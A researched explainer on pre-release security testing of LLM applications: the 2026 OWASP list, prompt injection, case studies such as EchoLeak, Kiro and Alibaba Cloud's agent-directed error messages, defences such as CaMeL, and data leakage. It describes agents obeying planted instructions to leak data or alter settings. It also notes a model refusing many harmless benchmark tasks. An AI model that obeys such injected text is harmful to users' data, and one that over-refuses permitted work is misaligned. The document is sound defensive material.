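# Security testing of enterprise AI applications before release: prompt injection, unsafe output and the other OWASP risk categories

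## What is an LLM application, and which threats does OWASP list?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. An LLM application is software that sends text to such a model and combines the reply with its own data, tools and screens. Companies build these applications to answer customers' questions, search contracts, write code and process invoices. Before release, many companies ask their own staff or a hired firm to attack the application to find out what an outsider could make it do. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a list of ten risks that gives testers and buyers shared terms for this work.

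### One request through a support assistant

A hypothetical online shop for kitchen appliances has a support assistant that reads customers' tickets, searches the company's documents, shows formatted replies and can issue refunds of up to 50 dollars. The shop rents the assistant's language model from an outside provider. The shop's developers supply the other parts: a system prompt (standing instructions to the model), a store of documents, tools for looking up orders and issuing refunds, the web page that displays the reply, and ordinary code that connects the parts. Because the model chooses which tools to call and may call several in a row, the assistant is also an agent.

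A customer submits a support ticket saying that a kettle arrived with a cracked lid and asking for a refund. When the ticket reaches the shop's server, it crosses a trust boundary, a point where data or requests pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted component and need checking. The server can check who has logged in, which orders that account owns and how long the message is, but not whether the customer is telling the truth.

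The application then searches the document store and adds the best matches to what the model will read, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The store holds the refund policy, help articles and resolved tickets, which customers partly wrote. Document search is therefore a trust boundary too, and the code there must check who wrote each passage and whether this customer may see it.

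Next the code assembles the context window, which is all the text the model receives for one reply. It contains the system prompt, descriptions of the tools, the ticket and the retrieved passages. The customer sees only the ticket, and the rest is the hidden context. The model receives everything as one stream, as Respan (2026), a company that sells testing tools, explains in its guide to the OWASP list. No trust boundary inside the context window separates the shop's instructions from a stranger's text. This allows prompt injection, which is input that makes the model behave in ways the developer did not intend.

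In this case the model issues a tool call for the order record. The code fetches the record and adds it to the context window, including a delivery note that the customer typed at checkout, so tool results have to be treated as untrusted, just as tickets are. The model then requests a refund of 18 dollars. This request puts money at risk because the model has just processed a stranger's text and the code receiving the request can pay out. Ordinary code has to confirm that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, that it hasn't already been refunded and that the amount is within the 50-dollar limit. If that limit appears only in the system prompt, the shop is relying on the model to follow it and has no check.

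Finally, the model writes a reply with bold text and a link. The customer's browser and the shop's support dashboard both display it. Each is an output sink, a component that uses the model's output, so the code must remove scripts and restrict links and images before they receive the reply.

### The ten categories of the 2026 list

OWASP's documents are free and it has no power to enforce them, but auditors and corporate buyers treat them as a baseline, according to Respan. Its best-known publication is a Top 10 for web applications. OWASP published the first list for LLM applications in 2023, a second edition, labelled 2025, in November 2024, and the current one on 3 August 2026. OWASP (2026) credits "hundreds of AI security experts" with developing it. The document grew from 46 pages to 122, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) by the penetration-testing firm Citadelo. OWASP's landing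 page still presented the 2025 list as the newest on 12 August, according to Eric's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (2026), so for a while it was easy to pick up the wrong edition.

In the table, an adapter is a small add-on file that changes how a model behaves. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so that software can search for similar texts.

| 2026 rank | Category | What goes wrong | 2025 rank | Move | 2023 rank |
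|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Input makes the model behave in ways the developer did not intend | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Confidential or regulated data gets out through an unauthorised channel | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | The application has more tools, permissions or autonomy than its task needs | 6 | +3 | 8 |
| 4 | Supply chain | A bought-in model, adapter, dataset or platform carries a flaw or is not what its label claims | 3 | −1 | 5 |
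| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Someone tampers with the data or the model, in training or later, and so changes its behaviour | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use causes outages, runaway bills or copying of the model | 10 | +4 | 4 |
| 7 | Misinformation | Wrong output looks credible enough to drive a decision or an action | 9 | +2 | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | An outsider extracts or reconstructs the system prompt, tool descriptions or other hidden context | 7 | −1 | – |
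| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in similarity search let outsiders steer results or reach other customers' data | 8 | −1 | – |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Another component uses the model's output without checking it | 5 | −5 | 2 |

Unbounded consumption rose four places in the 2026 list and excessive agency rose three, as Citadelo correctly reports. Several commentators nevertheless emphasized excessive agency, and *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from the web-security scanner vendor Invicti, wrongly calls its rise the biggest on the list. Excessive agency is the only category that rose in both revisions, from eighth to sixth to third. Unbounded consumption remains below the fourth place it held in 2023, when it was called "model denial of service".

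The ranking also changed less than it appears to have. Prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, supply chain, poisoning, hidden context exposure and embedding weaknesses are in the same relative order as in 2025. Their one-place drops happened because three other categories climbed past them and improper output handling fell to the bottom.

Some of the larger changes are in what the categories cover. Between 2023 and 2025, OWASP merged model theft into unbounded consumption and split "insecure plugin design" between excessive agency and supply chain. It also renamed "overreliance" as misinformation, which shifted the emphasis from the user's credulity to the output. In 2026, it broadened "system prompt leakage" into hidden context exposure. It ranked improper output handling lower but expanded it to include terminals, programs that fetch linked images automatically, and insecure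 code from coding assistants. It also added instructions hidden in images or audio to prompt injection. Respan reports that OWASP deliberately avoided creating new categories because thin ones would have fragmented the list.

An OWASP identifier is ambiguous without a year because the numbering changes between editions. LLM06 meant excessive agency in 2025 and now means unbounded consumption.

### How OWASP made the ranking

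Earlier editions of the list were based on a vote among practitioners, and the 2026 edition added incident data. The fullest account of the method is in an article by ReversingLabs, a software-security company, which draws on an interview with the project's founder, Steve Wilson. The team collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. It then built classifiers, programs that sort the records, and found 6,639 with enough detail to use.

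The vote counts for three quarters of the final ranking and the incident data for one quarter. The project leaders wanted to keep one noisy year of data from overturning the judgement of the people who attack and defend these systems. They thought a quarter was enough to move an entry by a tier where the two sources disagree sharply.

The weights alone do not reproduce the order if they are applied to rank positions. Prompt injection would fall out of the top ten on incident counts, so its incident rank is eleventh at best. With first place in the vote, its weighted average would be 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5 at best. OWASP is most confident about the entry for sensitive information disclosure, because the vote and the incidents agree. If that entry came second in both, its average would be 2, and it would top the list. Either the calculation used vote scores instead of ranks, with prompt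 injection far ahead, or the project leaders chose the top entry by judgement. Citadelo's account, in which expert opinion kept prompt injection first, is consistent with both explanations.

### Why prompt injection is first with so few incidents

OWASP attributes the low count of prompt injection incidents to a "defense effect", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." On this view, the count understates the danger because companies already spend heavily to contain it.

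The explanation is possible, but a count cannot establish it. The number of prompt-injection records is a product of several quantities:

records = attempts × share that succeed × share that become public × share filed under prompt injection

OWASP's argument is about the share of attacks that succeed. Suppose attackers make 100,000 attempts, 1% succeed, a tenth of the successes become public and the classifiers file all of those under prompt injection. The database then holds 100 prompt injection records. It would hold the same number if 10% succeeded, a tenth of those became public and the classifiers filed only a tenth of the public cases under prompt injection, even though attackers would have succeeded ten times as often.

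There is some reason to doubt that defences explain most of the low incident count. Teams also work hard to prevent data leaks, yet the incident count for leaks matches the vote. Wilson himself told ReversingLabs that attackers' injection techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. Defences around the model could still be stopping the damage, but showing this would take evidence other than a low count, such as a comparison between well-defended and poorly defended applications.

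Under-reporting probably plays a part. If the kitchen shop discovers that text in a ticket caused its assistant to issue an unjustified refund, it will fix the fault and has little reason to publish anything, whereas many countries require companies to report leaks of personal data. The figures also depend heavily on what a database includes. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, an open collection with more than 7,000 entries, accepts real breaches, published software flaws, research demonstrations and findings from red teams (people who attack a system to test it). It even includes one entry for each attack type in a popular scanning tool. Prompt injection could therefore make up very different shares of two collections of that size, even if attackers' behaviour were the same.

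Misclassification fits the pattern best. Prompt injection is a means of attack, and the resulting harm usually belongs to another category. OWASP's own definitions include this overlap. *LLM08*, the 2023 entry for excessive agency, and *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* both list prompt injection among the causes. The shop's unjustified refund could be classed as prompt injection because of the ticket or as excessive agency because of the payment. The open collection allows several labels per entry, and its sample record has exactly these two. If OWASP's classifiers gave each record a single label and tended to choose the consequence, prompt injection would look rare, while disclosure and excessive agency would look common. The incident data did support high rankings for those two categories. Counting every label that applies to each record, or having people re-read a sample, would show how much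 of the gap misclassification explains.

The voters may also overrate prompt injection. Advait Patel, a security engineer, pointed out to ReversingLabs that a vote measures what practitioners worry about and work on. Some contributors to the list sell protection against these attacks, including Palo Alto Networks, which describes its role in the press release from OWASP (2026). But there is a case for ranking prompt injection first regardless of how often it occurs, because every application that reads untrusted text is exposed and a successful injection can lead to most of the other harms on the list. A tester can accept that case without treating the rank as an estimate of how often attacks succeed.

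Misinformation shows the opposite gap, which is also the widest on the list. It ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top by incident count, and ended up seventh. Invicti attributes this to a change in use. The 2025 entry dealt mostly with people who trusted fluent answers too much, but model output now also triggers tool calls and authorises actions. The shop's assistant could misread the refund policy, tell a customer that a 30-day limit is 60 days, and pay out based on its own mistake. Such errors involve no attacker, which is a second reason for the high count, since they happen in ordinary use and the people affected have no motive to hide them. The lack of an attacker may also explain the low vote, if security specialists think first of adversaries.

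Larry Maccherone, founder of the company Lumenize, is sceptical of the excessive agency category. He told ReversingLabs that restricting an AI system's agency also limits its ability to find and repair its own weaknesses. This is a fair warning against removing tools indiscriminately, but a weaker objection to OWASP's category, which covers only agency beyond what the task requires. Permission to refund 5,000 dollars, for example, does not help a support assistant that only needs to refund 50.

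These doubts about counting don't affect the document's main advice to developers, which is to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled. For the shop, that means focusing on the refund check and the display of replies, where ordinary code can enforce a rule.

### The separate list for agents, and the limits of any list

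In December 2025 OWASP published a second list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. The LLM list covers the model as a component of an application, while the agentic list covers it as an actor that can call tools, keep memory between sessions and affect other systems. The shop needs both lists because its assistant issues refunds itself and finds resolved tickets through document search, which makes them a kind of memory. If the assistant only drafted replies for staff to approve, the LLM list would cover most of the risks. OWASP recommends reading the lists together, and the LLM list's entries for excessive agency and unbounded consumption refer readers to the agentic list.

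Both lists name kinds of failure but don't specify how many attempts a tester should make, with what access, or what counts as success. OWASP publishes separate testing guides for that. Respan suggests working through the ten categories and naming the feature that exposes the application to each one. In the shop's case, document search exposes the assistant to embedding weaknesses, the refund tool to excessive agency, and the formatted reply to improper output handling. Supply chain and poisoning risks are harder to test, because a tester who can only chat with the assistant cannot see where the model came from or who can edit the document store. If that tester reports no findings in those two categories, the shop still doesn't know whether it is exposed to them.

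Neither OWASP list is a certification. *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, from the compliance software vendor CyberSaint, states that neither is a compliance framework, though both map onto frameworks that are. An appendix to the 2026 document links its categories to nine outside frameworks, which helps a company organize its findings but does not show that anyone tested the application. If a supplier advertises an application as "tested against the OWASP Top 10", a buyer still needs to know at least which edition the testers used, which of the ten categories they were able to test, and what they tried.

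## How does prompt injection work, and why is there no complete fix?

Prompt injection works because nothing in the context window separates the shop's instructions from a stranger's text. Software splits all the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and joins them into one sequence. The model calculates which token is likely to come next, adds it to the sequence and repeats until the reply is complete. Every earlier token can affect which one comes next. A sentence that reads like an instruction to the assistant can therefore change the reply when it appears in a ticket to the kitchen shop, just as the system prompt can.

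Developers use special markers to show where the system prompt ends and the user's message begins, and model providers train their models to give the system prompt more weight. This makes the model less likely to follow an attacker's instructions, but nothing in the software prevents it from doing so. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) cites Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor, who likewise says that no reliable mechanism enforces different privileges for system prompts, users' messages and retrieved content. Results also vary from run to run, so an attack that fails nine times may work on the tenth.

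### Why SQL injection has a fix

SQL is the language programs use to query databases. Many early websites built their queries by pasting a visitor's text into a command, so a visitor who typed fragments of SQL into a search box could change the command and read or alter the whole database. Parameterised queries solve this problem. The developer sends the database a command with a placeholder, and the database works out the command's structure before inserting the visitor's text as a value. No input can then change that structure.

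In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which warns against treating the two as the same problem. The article points out that a database processes commands and values differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. Detecting attacks, marking untrusted passages and training the model to favour instructions all try to add a distinction between instructions and data that the technology lacks. The article concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

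Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", named it after SQL injection because he saw the same underlying problem in both. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes that problem as mixing trusted and untrusted content. David C accepts the resemblance but worries that it leads experienced web developers to expect an equivalent of the parameterised query. The two views are compatible, since David C's concern is about the remedy rather than the fault.

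The argument rests on how current models work and doesn't prove that a fix is impossible. A future model might receive instructions and data through separate channels. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while agents and their defences depend on the current class of models. They also note that deliberately misleading pictures can still fool image-recognition systems after more than a decade of research.

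David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority for them. Programmers can usually fix such a program by making it check on whose behalf it is acting. David C argues that with a language model they can only make the confusion rarer and its consequences smaller, so a company that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may have to do the job without an LLM.

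### Direct, indirect, cross-modal and stored injection

Direct prompt injection comes from the person using the application. For example, a customer might type text into a shop's chat window that makes the assistant ignore the refund policy. Indirect injection arrives in content that the model processes during someone else's session, such as a web page, an email or a delivery note. The user is often the victim of an indirect attack, and checking the user's login does not reveal the attacker.

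Cross-modal injection hides the instruction in an image, recording or other non-text format, where filters that only inspect text can miss it. Stored injection stays in a document store or an agent's memory and takes effect later. If the shop files a malicious ticket among its resolved cases, document search may retrieve it weeks later while the assistant is helping a different customer. The categories overlap. For example, an instruction hidden in a photograph attached to that ticket could be indirect, cross-modal and stored at once.

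Jailbreaking means getting a model to produce content that its provider trained it to refuse. Willison treats it as a separate issue from prompt injection and complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss both as chatbots saying embarrassing things. OWASP's wider definition makes the two harder to separate, because it counts a user's attempt to override the system prompt as direct injection. The difference matters to a company commissioning a test, because a hundred attempts to make a shop's AI assistant write something offensive would reveal very little about whether text in a delivery note can trigger a refund.

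### Damage depends on what the model can reach

An injected prompt can make a model do only what the surrounding application allows. David C advises developers to assume, as a worst case, that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. OWASP's excessive agency category covers applications that give the model too many functions, too many permissions or too much autonomy.

Excess functions are tools that the task doesn't need. The shop's developers might connect a general email tool when the assistant only has to answer the open ticket. Excess permissions let a necessary tool do too much, as when the refund tool uses an account that can refund any order. Excess autonomy means the model's decision takes effect without an independent check. The shop can fix the first problem by removing the email tool, the second by restricting the refund tool's account, and the third by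 requiring an independent check before each payment.

Suppose an injection succeeds and the assistant calls the refund tool. If ordinary code enforces the shop's refund rules, an attacker with one order can cost the shop at most 50 dollars. If the tool accepts any order number and the shop has 3,000 refundable orders, the shop could lose 150,000 dollars, even though the model is no more vulnerable to injection.

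David C quotes a simple rule from an online discussion: a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. While handling a ticket, the assistant could then do only what the customer could do on the shop's website. The rule becomes more restrictive when sources mix. If document search adds a passage by a second customer, a strict reading leaves the assistant with only the privileges that both customers share, which may not include looking up either one's order. OpenAI, in its guidance on agents for companies, asks for permission checks that still work when an agent is mistaken or misaligned, so they also limit errors that involve no attacker.

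An AI application is vulnerable to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". An attacker needs untrusted content to carry the instructions, private data to steal and an external channel through which to receive it. The shop's assistant meets all three conditions because it can see order records, reads strangers' tickets and writes replies containing links. Willison lists 17 cases since April 2023 in which researchers reported this kind of theft from products including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. Vendors usually responded by blocking the external channel, presumably because people used the products to work with private data and outside content.

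### EchoLeak: a chain of failed boundaries

The best-documented case is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their emails, files and chats. Researchers at Aim Security showed that an outsider could obtain internal data by sending an employee an email. The employee didn't have to click on anything, only use Copilot for normal work. Aim gave the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

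*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack chain from public accounts. Microsoft's prompt injection classifier let through the email, which resembled ordinary business correspondence. Copilot's document search then put the outsider's text into the same context window as the employee's internal files, with no rule to keep them apart. Copilot followed the email's instructions and wrote a reply containing an external link with internal data in the address. A filter should have removed the link but did not recognise the notation.

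The software that displayed the reply loaded images automatically, so a link to an image needed no click. A content security policy, which tells a browser which domains a page may contact, blocked unknown servers, but it permitted a Microsoft service that could fetch other addresses on request. This service passed the data on.

Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found further problems in May and took five months in all. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, considered this very slow and attributed it partly to the novelty of the flaw. Microsoft made the final repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and published its advisory on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral describe changes that strip certain links and images from incoming external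 content, as well as reported options to keep outside messages out of some answers. These changes limit how malicious content can get in and how data can get out, but the model is no better at distinguishing instructions from quoted text.

Microsoft stated that nobody had exploited the flaw. Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that there was no evidence of attacks on customers, although the default settings had exposed most organisations. The known thefts were researchers' demonstrations, so Reddy and Gujral overstate the case when they call EchoLeak the first known weaponised prompt injection to cause concrete data theft from a production system. Willison (2025) called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Unlike those attacks, EchoLeak didn't require the victim to click.

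The case is good evidence that several imperfect layers of defence can fail together, because one attacker can study and defeat each in turn. It is weaker evidence about which repair works best. Reddy and Gujral predict that strictly limiting the addresses the display software may contact would have stopped the theft, but that labelling external text would not have been enough. They based this prediction on the published attack chain and ran no experiments.

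### When the way out or the attacker is unexpected

Kiro is Amazon's programming environment with a built-in AI agent. The security company Mindgard found that a hostile project could make the agent send out sensitive local information (The Hacker News, *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers*, 2026). A developer had to open the project in a particular way and send the agent a message, but any message would do. The agent treated the project's text as instructions, read local data and wrote it into a settings file. Another Kiro feature then acted on the changed settings and contacted an outside server. Amazon fixed the flaw in January 2026, before the August publication.

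The Kiro agent could send data out without a tool for doing so, because it had permission to edit a settings file. A reviewer who lists only the tools with obvious network access would miss this risk. Fogel told Poireault about a related problem in some attacks, where the agent's own output changed the limits of the sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it.

In December 2026, Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool returned error messages with instructions asking AI agents for details including the user's login name and email address, the agent's task and operating instructions, and the tools it could use. The company told customers that this was a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and that it would stop returning such messages as prompts, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026).

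The cause remains unclear, because the company blamed a high rate of requests but the developer who found the messages could trigger one with a single request. Another forum user could not reproduce them, and no evidence has emerged that any agent handed over the data. The developer confirmed that the connection carried a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's domain. A certificate identifies the sender of a message, but an agent that obeys every authenticated sender will also follow instructions from its suppliers. The kitchen shop should therefore treat replies from its payment provider and delivery company as data too.

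### Training, filters, approval and least privilege

Model providers can train a model to ignore instructions in untrusted content. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured how well this protects different models. They used MultiAgentDojo, their adaptation of the AgentDojo benchmark, in which agents carry out simulated office, banking and travel tasks while reading planted attacks. Without added defences, attacks succeeded in 36.1% of 949 runs against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. The rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was also low, at 2.1%, but it completed only 28% of ordinary tasks, so it may have been too weak to carry out many of the attacks.

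Zero successes in 949 runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. At that rate, 100,000 hostile messages would produce about 400 successes, even if attackers used nothing better than the benchmark's attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating the result as evidence of general resistance, because large tests with attacks adapted to their targets have broken every frontier model tested.

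A company that rents its model cannot retrain it at will, and training can also make a model too cautious. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks, possibly because it recognised the benchmark as a security test. They also found that it completed 67 of the 97 tasks without added defences. These counts add up to more than 97, so the refusals either came from a different setup or did not always end the task.

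Guardrails are filters or classifiers outside the model. They are quick to add, but Willison distrusts products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, because that is a failing grade in web security. If every attempt independently had a 5% chance of getting through, an attacker would have better than even odds of success after 14 attempts and a 92% chance after 50. Real attempts are not independent, which can help the attacker because wording that gets past the filter once will probably do so again. A stricter filter also blocks more genuine messages, perhaps including a ticket that quotes a kettle's operating instructions. David C still thinks making attacks harder is worthwhile, particularly if the company watches for failed tool calls while an attacker is refining an attempt.

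With human approval, a person reviews the model's chosen action before it takes effect. If the shop receives 400 refund requests a day and each takes a minute to review, approval takes nearly seven hours of staff time a day. Tired or overloaded reviewers may also approve unsafe actions, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) propose sorting actions by risk. Reading harmless data would need only a basic check, changes within the user's own environment would need a light confirmation, and payments or external emails would need stronger approval. This leaves reviewers with fewer and more important decisions. However, approval could not have stopped EchoLeak unless someone had inspected replies before the software displayed them.

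Least privilege means giving each component only the access it needs. It is the most dependable of these measures because ordinary code enforces the same limit whether or not an injection has succeeded. The drawbacks are lost features and the work of defining permissions for each task. It also can't prevent misuse of access that the task requires.

### Designs that keep untrusted text away from control

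Some designs restrict what the model can do after it has read untrusted text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that such text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six design patterns, each of which gives up some flexibility.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and does not see their results | Cause the wrong listed action |
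| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside data | Alter the content of a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | Isolated models each read one document and return a tightly limited answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about the attacker's own document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text without tools | Falsify the values that the reading model extracts |
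| Code then execute | The planning model writes a program that calls tools and reading models | Falsify values that pass through the program |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's message before the model writes the final answer | Influence the step that came before the removal |

"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" recommends the action selector and context minimisation patterns for a customer service chatbot. A shop's assistant could then choose among showing an order's status, starting a return, requesting a refund that code then checks, and passing the ticket to staff. It would no longer be able to work out an unusual solution from old tickets, which may have been one reason for using a language model.

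Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test for a whole agent. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties in one session: it processes untrusted input, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. The third property is broader than Willison's, which covers only ways to send data out, so the rule also applies to the shop's unjustified refund, where no data leaves. The shop's assistant has all three properties and therefore needs human approval or another reliable check. A refund limit enforced in code could be that check for payments, but it would not stop data from leaving through a link.

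Meta says the rule is meant to supplement least privilege and acknowledges that a compliant design can fail if users confirm warnings blindly. Fogel told Poireault that research has already demonstrated attacks with only two of the properties present. The rule is meant to prevent the most serious consequences, so an agent that follows it may still, for example, give a user false information that an attacker planted.

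### CaMeL's security and usefulness

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a working system that develops the dual LLM and code-then-execute patterns. Suppose an employee at the shop asks an agent to summarise a ticket and email the summary to the warehouse. The planning model receives the request and the tool descriptions but not the ticket. It writes a short program that fetches the ticket, has it summarised and sends the result to the warehouse's address. A separate interpreter runs the program, and a quarantined model without tools writes the summary.

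An instruction hidden in the ticket can distort the summary but cannot add a second recipient, because the program is already fixed. CaMeL also labels each value with its sources and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's policies. If the program had taken the recipient's address from the ticket, a policy could block the email.

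Tallam and Miller report that the original CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks under its strict policy. Later measurements vary widely. Two come from developers of competing systems. *SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL on the full AgentDojo benchmark with adapted code, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran it on the banking tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it in multi-agent systems with the policies switched off. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted it for agents that operate a computer through the screen.

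| Study | Setup | Successful attacks with CaMeL | Usefulness with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* | All AgentDojo tasks | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 ordinary tasks completed (30%) |
| *The LLMbda Calculus* | AgentDojo banking tasks, GPT-5.2, policies on | None | 18 of 48 runs completed (37.5%), about half the rate without policies |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | Several agents, five models, policies off | 0.2% on average, against 12.9% without CaMeL | 21.6 percentage points lower on average, 13.4 for the two strongest models |
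| Foerster and colleagues | Computer use through the screen, policies off | No injected actions possible by design, but other manipulation remains | Up to 57% of frontier models' unprotected performance |

The security results agree much more closely than the usefulness results. The 37.5% comes from 16 tasks run three times each and has a margin of error of about 27 points. SecureClaw's developers had to adapt CaMeL's code for their comparison, and they had a stake in the outcome because their own system, which completed 59 of the 97 ordinary tasks, was part of it. Ilia Shumailov, a co-author of the original CaMeL paper, worked on both of the more favourable studies, so those teams also had a stake. Results depend on setup too, because CaMeL's planner must write its program before seeing any tool's output, and Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add descriptions of each output's format to get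 reasonable results. A company considering CaMeL would learn more from trying it on its own tasks than from averaging these percentages.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found a weakness in how CaMeL agents pass requests to each other. One agent can safely hold untrusted text as data but then paste it into a request to another agent, which treats the whole request as a trusted instruction. Every remaining successful attack in their tests used this route. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately and makes the interpreter enforce the separation. It reduced successful attacks to zero and lowered usefulness by a further 3.2 percentage points on average in a benchmark of industrial tasks.

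When an agent operates a computer through its screen, the planner has to anticipate far more situations. The plans in Foerster and colleagues' work averaged 41 tool calls, compared with 5 in AgentDojo. An attacker can't add a step to such a plan but can mislead the model that reads the screen, so that the program follows the wrong prepared branch. For instance, an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could get the agent to click through to a malicious site. Policies are hard to apply here because the same click may close a window or delete a file.

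CaMeL has other drawbacks. Tallam and Miller estimate that using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls, and that reading ten emails could take more than ten seconds at the speeds of older models. Someone must also write and maintain a policy for every tool. Even with these policies, secrets can leak through side effects such as how long a program runs or how often it repeats a step.

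CaMeL also depends on the user's request being trustworthy. That is reasonable when an employee asks for a summary, but the shop's public assistant takes requests from strangers. The developers could write the trusted request themselves and treat each ticket purely as data, but only if they know in advance which actions a ticket may lead to. Foerster and colleagues identify this as a basic limit of such designs, which work poorly when the untrusted text itself determines which steps the agent must take. For example, a customer who asks the shop to cancel one item, change the delivery address and refund the difference is giving the assistant instructions it is supposed to follow.

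## How does an application leak sensitive information?

Sensitive information disclosure, second on OWASP's list, can result from an attack such as prompt injection, but also from a programming error or a customer's ordinary question. Infosecurity Magazine describes a typical case in which users accidentally enter personal data or passwords and the application later reveals them to someone else.

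### Where the leaked data comes from

The right fix depends on where the data was before it leaked. In the table, fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a company's own examples. The retriever is the code that searches the document store and selects passages, and the vector store is the database that holds the passages' embeddings.

| Source | Example at the kitchen shop | Who could see it | Control that should stop the leak |
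|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Addresses in old tickets that the shop used for fine-tuning | Anyone who can use the model | Removal of personal data before training |
| Current context | A staff note about suspected fraud in an order record | The customer in the session, and anyone who reads the logs | Tools that return only the fields the task needs |
| Another session or memory | A saved reply with someone else's address | The next customer who receives the saved reply | Separate storage for each account, and prompt deletion |
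| Retrieved documents | Another customer's resolved ticket | Any customer whose question resembles it | A permission check in the retriever |
| Hidden context | The payment provider's access key in the system prompt | Anyone who gets the assistant to reveal it | Keeping secrets out of the context window |
| Stored embeddings | Numerical versions of all resolved tickets | Anyone who can read the vector store or a backup | Restricted access and encryption |

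Training data is the hardest to protect once a model has learned it. A ticketing system can show a ticket to one person and hide it from another, but nobody can control those differences in access once the ticket is in the model, according to OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats*, a chapter of a free online guide to AI security. The shop rents its model, so its tickets would get in only if the shop fine-tuned the model on them or the provider trained on customers' inputs. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* calls the second possibility a common fear that is unfounded in the vast majority of cases. However, the provider receives the whole context window as readable text and may log it, so a break-in at the provider could expose it.

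Leaks from the current context often start with a tool that returns too much. If a customer asks a shop's assistant when a kettle will arrive and the order tool returns the complete record, including a fraud note, the assistant may mention the note along with the delivery date. The shop can prevent this by having the tool return only the delivery status. An output filter might also catch the note, and the OWASP AI Exchange recommends such filters as a final safeguard, but they are hard to tune. The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* suggests searching the reply for any series of digits when a test asks for a person's phone number. If the shop used that rule as a live filter, it would block every reply containing a price in digits or a numeric order number, and it would miss a phone number written out in words.

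Saved replies and agent memory can carry data from one session into another. Suppose the shop saves the answer to "Where is my order?" to avoid paying the model provider twice, then gives it to the next customer who asks the same question. RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* recommends disabling, encrypting or purging stored memory that an application no longer needs. Encryption protects the data from someone who copies the storage, but not from an application that decrypts it for the wrong customer, so the shop also has to tie each saved item to an account.

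Someone who obtains the stored embeddings may be able to reconstruct part of the original text. The OWASP AI Exchange calls this embedding inversion and notes that it requires only read access to the vector store and no queries to the model. Limiting how many questions a customer can ask the assistant therefore does not prevent it. Many vector stores also keep the original passage next to its embedding, so a thief can read the text directly.

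### Why access control belongs in the retriever

In the shop's ticketing system, only the customer who wrote a ticket and the support staff can open it. When the shop adds resolved tickets to document search, software splits them into passages and computes an embedding for each, but it doesn't necessarily copy the permissions. The OWASP AI Exchange warns that vector stores rarely enforce the source system's access rules for each document. When a customer asks about a cracked kettle, the search may then return another customer's complaint as the best match.

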